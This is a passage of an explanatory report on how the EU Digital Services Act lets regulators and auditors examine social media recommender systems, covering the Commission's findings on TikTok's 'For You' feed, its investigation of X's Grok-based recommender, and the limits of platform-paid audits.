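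It is also unclear how much detail researchers could publish. They must make their results freely available, but the Irish regulator expects them to consider non-disclosure agreements when they ask for commercially sensitive data. A team might therefore learn the exact weight a ranking formula gives a comment but be able to report only that it was high.

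## Regulators' investigations and paid annual audits

The European Commission supervises the largest platforms directly under the DSA. Researchers have to apply for data, but the Commission can order a company to hand over documents, explain its algorithms and admit inspectors. It has opened investigations into the feeds of TikTok, X, Facebook and Instagram, but by early December 2026 it had not announced a final decision on how any of them ranks posts.

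### What the Commission can demand

| DSA article | What the company must do | What this could reveal about ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Describe the main ranking parameters in its terms and conditions, in plain language | The most important criteria |
| 34 and 35 | Assess the risks its service creates, including through its recommender system, and reduce them | Which harms the company recognises, and how serious it thinks they are |
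| 37 | Pay an independent firm to audit its compliance every year | Whether an outside firm accepts the company's evidence |
| 40(3) | Explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms when a regulator asks | The form of the formula and the results of past tests |
| 69 | Admit inspectors and give them access to its algorithms | The code, models and settings in use |
| 72 | Give the Commission access to databases and algorithms for monitoring | Changes over time |

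The description under Article 27 is public, and companies publish edited versions of their risk assessments and audits. The information they give the Commission under the other articles is generally confidential.

Article 27 requires companies to give reasons for the relative importance of their criteria, but it doesn't require numbers. A platform could write that finishing a video matters more than liking it without saying whether it counts twice as much or a hundred times as much. X went further than the article requires when it published its weights.

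Officials who used Articles 40(3), 69 and 72 together could read the weights, examine the trained model and see the results of past A/B tests. Article 35 lists testing and adapting recommender systems as a way to reduce risk, so officials can also press a company to run new tests, which vetted researchers can't do. Fines for breaking the rules can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission can also request information without opening a formal case. In October 2024 it asked about the parameters behind the algorithms of YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok, according to *Timeframe for the investigations into online platforms under the Digital Services Act* (Sommen, 2025), a written question from a member of the European Parliament. The Commission's list of enforcement actions, updated on 6 November 2026, shows no formal DSA proceedings against YouTube or Google Search, only requests for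 information. It links to announcements of the requests but not to the companies' answers.

### The findings against TikTok

The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024. *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), by the German campaign group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, counts five sets of preliminary findings since then. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation that the company can answer before the Commission decides. Two of the five, from February and November 2026, concern the design of the feed.

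In February the Commission said TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender encouraged compulsive use. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had ignored warning signs such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. The Commission drew on TikTok's risk reports, internal data and documents, its answers to requests for information, scientific research and interviews with experts. It wanted TikTok to adapt the recommender, but its more specific proposals were for other features, such as disabling infinite scroll over time and adding effective screen breaks.

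The findings of 6 November deal with ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission calls the resulting sequences of videos "rabbit holes". It found provisionally that TikTok had neither assessed the risk properly nor done enough to reduce it. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials called this the first time EU regulators had directly challenged engagement-based recommendation on a major social media platform.

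Investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. Officials said that one such video could look harmless, but that hundreds or thousands could damage a person's well-being. The case therefore concerns how often TikTok's ranking shows people similar videos, not whether TikTok should have deleted them.

The investigators studied some 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and system-design specialists, and also used TikTok's internal documents and data as evidence. They found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

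That is reasonable for a claim about outcomes, because a test account can record whether dieting videos return after someone taps "not interested". But according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, the Commission also said that TikTok's algorithm gives viewing time and interactions more weight than what users say they want. The order of a feed alone can't establish this claim about the formula.

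Suppose a feed scores each video by adding 0.01 for each second a person is predicted to watch, adding the chance of a like, and subtracting twice the chance of a tap on "not interested". For one viewer, the predictions for a dieting video are 40 seconds, a 5% chance of a like and a 10% chance of "not interested". For a cooking video, they are 12 seconds, 8% and 1%.

| Rule | Dieting video | Cooking video | Shown first |
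|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 + 0.05 − 0.20 = 0.25 | 0.12 + 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.18 | Dieting |
| No weight on viewing time | 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15 | 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06 | Cooking |
| "Not interested" counts 3 | 0.40 + 0.05 − 0.30 = 0.15 | 0.12 + 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.17 | Cooking |

Either change would put the cooking video first. Someone who saw only the original order couldn't tell whether the weight on viewing time was too high, the penalty was too low, or the model had underestimated the chance that this viewer would reject the dieting video. TikTok's internal documents could show which it was, but the Commission has not published them or any weights.

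### What removing viewing time would mean

The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, stop relying on viewing time and make its controls easier to reach, according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). It also wants the algorithm tested regularly.

The demand about viewing time is unusually specific for a regulator, but it can be interpreted in more than one way. TikTok could set the value weight on predicted viewing time to zero and still use records of past viewing as signals in the models that predict likes. Lingering on one dieting video might then still raise the predicted chance that the user will like the next one. To prevent that, TikTok would also have to remove viewing time from the models' inputs, and a regulator would need access to those inputs to check that it had.

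Likes can also mislead. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie points out that people may like or share a video because they think its subject deserves attention, or save it to criticise later, without wanting to see more like it.

Officials said the case had directly inspired part of the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026. The Act would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Its effect depends largely on how regulators interpret "solely". If a company added one prediction based on user surveys and gave it a tiny weight, its formula would no longer consist only of engagement signals, but the feed would hardly change. To prevent this, the rule would need a minimum weight or a test of what children see.

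### TikTok's rating of its own risk

The Commission's complaint about risk assessment concerns documents that TikTok writes itself. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the company's 2025 report. TikTok calls repeated videos on such themes "Concentrated Content" and acknowledges that they may harm well-being even when each video follows its rules.

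But TikTok doesn't rate this risk separately. It places it in a category called Online Engagement Risks, together with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges, and rates the whole category:

| Measure | TikTok's rating |
|---|---|
| Severity | Medium-High |
| Probability | Likely |
| Risk before safeguards | Medium-High |
| Risk after safeguards | Medium |

Combining several risks in one rating causes the same difficulty as combining several goals in one ranking score. If TikTok became much better at stopping dangerous challenges, the category's rating could fall even though nobody's feed had become less repetitive. TikTok describes the risks to adults separately from the risks to users with a declared age of 13 to 17, but the ratings cover both groups.

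Isola also found little information about what TikTok recommends after someone watches a first video on a sensitive theme. Nobody outside the company can check why safeguards reduce the risk from Medium-High to Medium without knowing how often similar videos follow, whether they become more extreme and whether they keep the person watching longer.

### The undisclosed tolerance for repetition

TikTok's main safeguard against Concentrated Content is a set of "dispersion" models. They are supposed to stop the feed from recommending a series of similar videos on themes that TikTok permits but considers potentially harmful in large amounts. Dispersion resembles the final ranking stage, which re-orders a list for variety.

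TikTok doesn't disclose how much repetition the models allow. It says only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". The missing number could make an enormous difference. If a rule permits at most k videos on a theme in any n consecutive videos, then over a long session

largest possible share of the feed = k / n

A rule that allowed two such videos in any three would let the theme fill 134 of the first 200 videos, while a rule that allowed one in any ten would limit it to 20. TikTok could accurately describe either rule as avoiding a series of similar videos.

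The result also depends on what counts as a theme. If the system treated dieting, calorie counting, weight-loss exercise, "what I eat in a day" and before-and-after pictures as five separate themes, the stricter rule would allow each one video in ten, and together they could still fill half the feed. An auditor would therefore need to know the theme definitions as well as the limit, or measure the feed directly.

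### Removals as evidence for a rule about permitted videos

TikTok partly justified its Medium rating with figures on the videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola objects that dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules. The number of removals can't show whether someone who has already been shown four permitted dieting videos still receives a fifth.

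The removal figures are relevant to part of the rating, because the rating also covers dangerous challenges, which TikTok does delete. The figures would have been less misleading if TikTok had rated each risk separately. Isola also criticises the evidence for TikTok's user controls, because the company measured how many people used the controls but not whether those people's feeds changed.

Better evidence may exist. Martin writes that, according to an internal TikTok review reported by Bloomberg, the company had a control group of about 10% of its users, from whom it withheld design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The changes sound similar to dispersion, though Martin doesn't call them that. The control group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. In August, US senators demanded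 answers from TikTok about the case.

If TikTok assigned people to the control group at random, comparing them with everyone else would show the safeguard's effect. For example, if 6% of the control group and 4% of other users saw at least ten videos on one sensitive theme in a day, the safeguard would have reduced the share of such users by a third. But the company could make this comparison only because it had left some users without a protection it expected to help. A regulator that asks for regular tests would have to decide when such a control group is acceptable.

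### TikTok's response

TikTok rejects both sets of findings. In February a spokesperson called them "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November the company said the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented how the platform works. It also said TikTok gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

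TikTok can now examine the Commission's evidence and reply in writing. It would answer the accusation far better with figures showing how often users receive long runs of similar videos, with and without the safeguards, than with another count of removals. Figures on what happened in the days after people tapped "not interested" would also test its claim about user control.

Stokel-Walker cites a report that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025. The largest possible fine, 6% of revenue, would be about $11 billion at that level. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie argues that the Commission could act before a final decision, because the DSA allows interim measures when users risk serious harm.

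Officials acknowledged that other platforms also lead people into rabbit holes. Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design* noted that the Commission was still investigating this effect on Facebook and Instagram. That inquiry began in 2024 and had produced no preliminary finding when the Commission announced its case against TikTok's feed.

### X's recommender under investigation

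The Commission opened its case against X on 18 December 2023. On 17 January 2025 it gave the company until 15 February to supply detailed documentation on its recommender system, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued additional investigatory measures regarding X's recommender system*. The demand also covered changes X had already made to the algorithm. Armangau (2025) reported in *European Commission seeks more information from X on algorithms* that the Commission was interested in the prominence X gave to certain accounts.

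The European Commission also ordered X to keep documents about future changes to the recommender until the end of 2025, according to JURIST's *European Commission requests information from X under the Digital Services Act* (2025). These documents could provide the dated history of ranking changes, including any temporary boosts, that the 2020 Facebook experiment lacked.

The Commission also sought access to some of X's commercial APIs, which let outside software retrieve data from the platform. With enough access, officials could compare X's account of its recommender with what happened to actual posts.

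On 26 January 2026, six days after X published code for its new Grok-based recommender, the Commission extended the case to cover X's switch to it. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* reports that officials are examining whether X properly assessed and reduced all the systemic risks linked to its recommender systems, including the effects of the change. A decision will have to distinguish between at least two designs, since X was using the older one when the investigation started.

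The Commission opened a separate investigation the same day into the Grok chatbot on X, which users had asked to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), one question is whether X should have sent the Commission a special risk report before adding Grok's functions to the platform. If the report was required, failing to write it could be a breach regardless of what the functions did.

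Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as a "low risk item". A company that decides both which risks to assess and how to rate them can leave a major change to its service out of its reports.

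The Commission said it might send more questions, conduct interviews or inspections, and impose interim measures if X made no meaningful adjustments, according to Law Society Gazette's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026). By 6 November 2026, it had announced no decision on the recommender. Its enforcement list has only one entry for X after the investigation opened, the July approval of X's compliance plan following the €120 million fine, which concerned other matters. On 3 December, Vergnolle still described the Grok investigation as undecided.

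### What a paid audit can establish

The Commission can't investigate every platform each year, so the DSA also relies on private auditors. Under Article 37, each company hires an independent firm to check whether it has met its obligations, including those on ranking parameters, risk assessment and mitigation. The firm's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the firm can't examine something, it must explain why. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't.

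The platform chooses and pays its auditor, so a firm that wants the next year's contract has a reason to avoid conflict. The law limits this problem. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services on the audited subjects in the previous 12 months and must promise not to do so in the following 12. Its fee can't depend on the result, and it can't audit the same platform under Article 37 for more than ten consecutive years. Ten years is still a long commercial relationship, though, and these rules don't give the regulator or users a say in which firm the platform hires.

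Companies pay for their own financial audits too, but financial auditors can check the accounts against detailed standards. The DSA has no equivalent standard for how many similar videos a feed may show in a row, so an auditor has to create a benchmark or accept the company's. If TikTok's policy is to adjust its tolerance as new information arrives, an auditor can confirm that staff review the tolerance regularly without determining whether it is low enough.

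Auditors often test a sample of records to see whether a company follows its own procedures. If a fraction q of all ranking changes skipped a required safety review, the chance of finding no missing review in a random sample of n changes would be

(1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 5% and n = 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. An auditor who checked 59 changes and found a review for every one could therefore be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all changes had skipped it. This would be good evidence about the company's procedures, but a reviewer could have approved all 59 changes while the feed became more repetitive.

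The law gives auditors access to the data they need for further tests. They could take the feeds of a random sample of users, measure the longest run of videos on sensitive themes in each, and compare the results before and after a change to dispersion. They could also check the value weights against the company's public description of its main parameters. Such tests could support a clear opinion only if someone set a limit in advance.

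Annual reports and audits don't necessarily reduce a risk. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified the risk, but it remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual risk reports. The Act also required yearly audits during that period. The case concerns advertisements, not the ranking of ordinary posts, and Meta can still contest the finding.

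Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie suggests an independent audit with published results for the algorithm tests the Commission wants from TikTok. The Commission hasn't specified what those tests should measure. If it set the measure and the limit, an auditor could judge TikTok's feed against a standard the company hadn't chosen.

### Tests behind closed doors

In the TikTok case, the Commission has tested what the feed showed and whether the controls worked, as well as reviewing documents. It has not said that it tested individual value weights, and one official's remark about the exact algorithm suggests that it did not aim to. In the X case, the Commission has demanded more information about the formula's inner workings, but it has not published what it learned from X's answers.

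Officials keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't adapt to them. The concern is reasonable, since a company that recognised the test accounts could show them a more varied feed. But outsiders can't judge the tests because they don't know how investigators chose the 20,000 videos, how many accounts investigators used or how closely those accounts behaved like real people. In academic audits of TikTok and YouTube, such choices could change the results substantially.

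TikTok can see the evidence against it and look for errors, but researchers who might find different ones can't. A final decision could reveal more. The Commission has published its decisions fining X and the shopping platform Temu, but by 6 November it had listed only a press release for its €550 million fine on AliExpress. Even a published decision could leave out TikTok's value weights and its tolerance for repetition, because the law protects business secrets.
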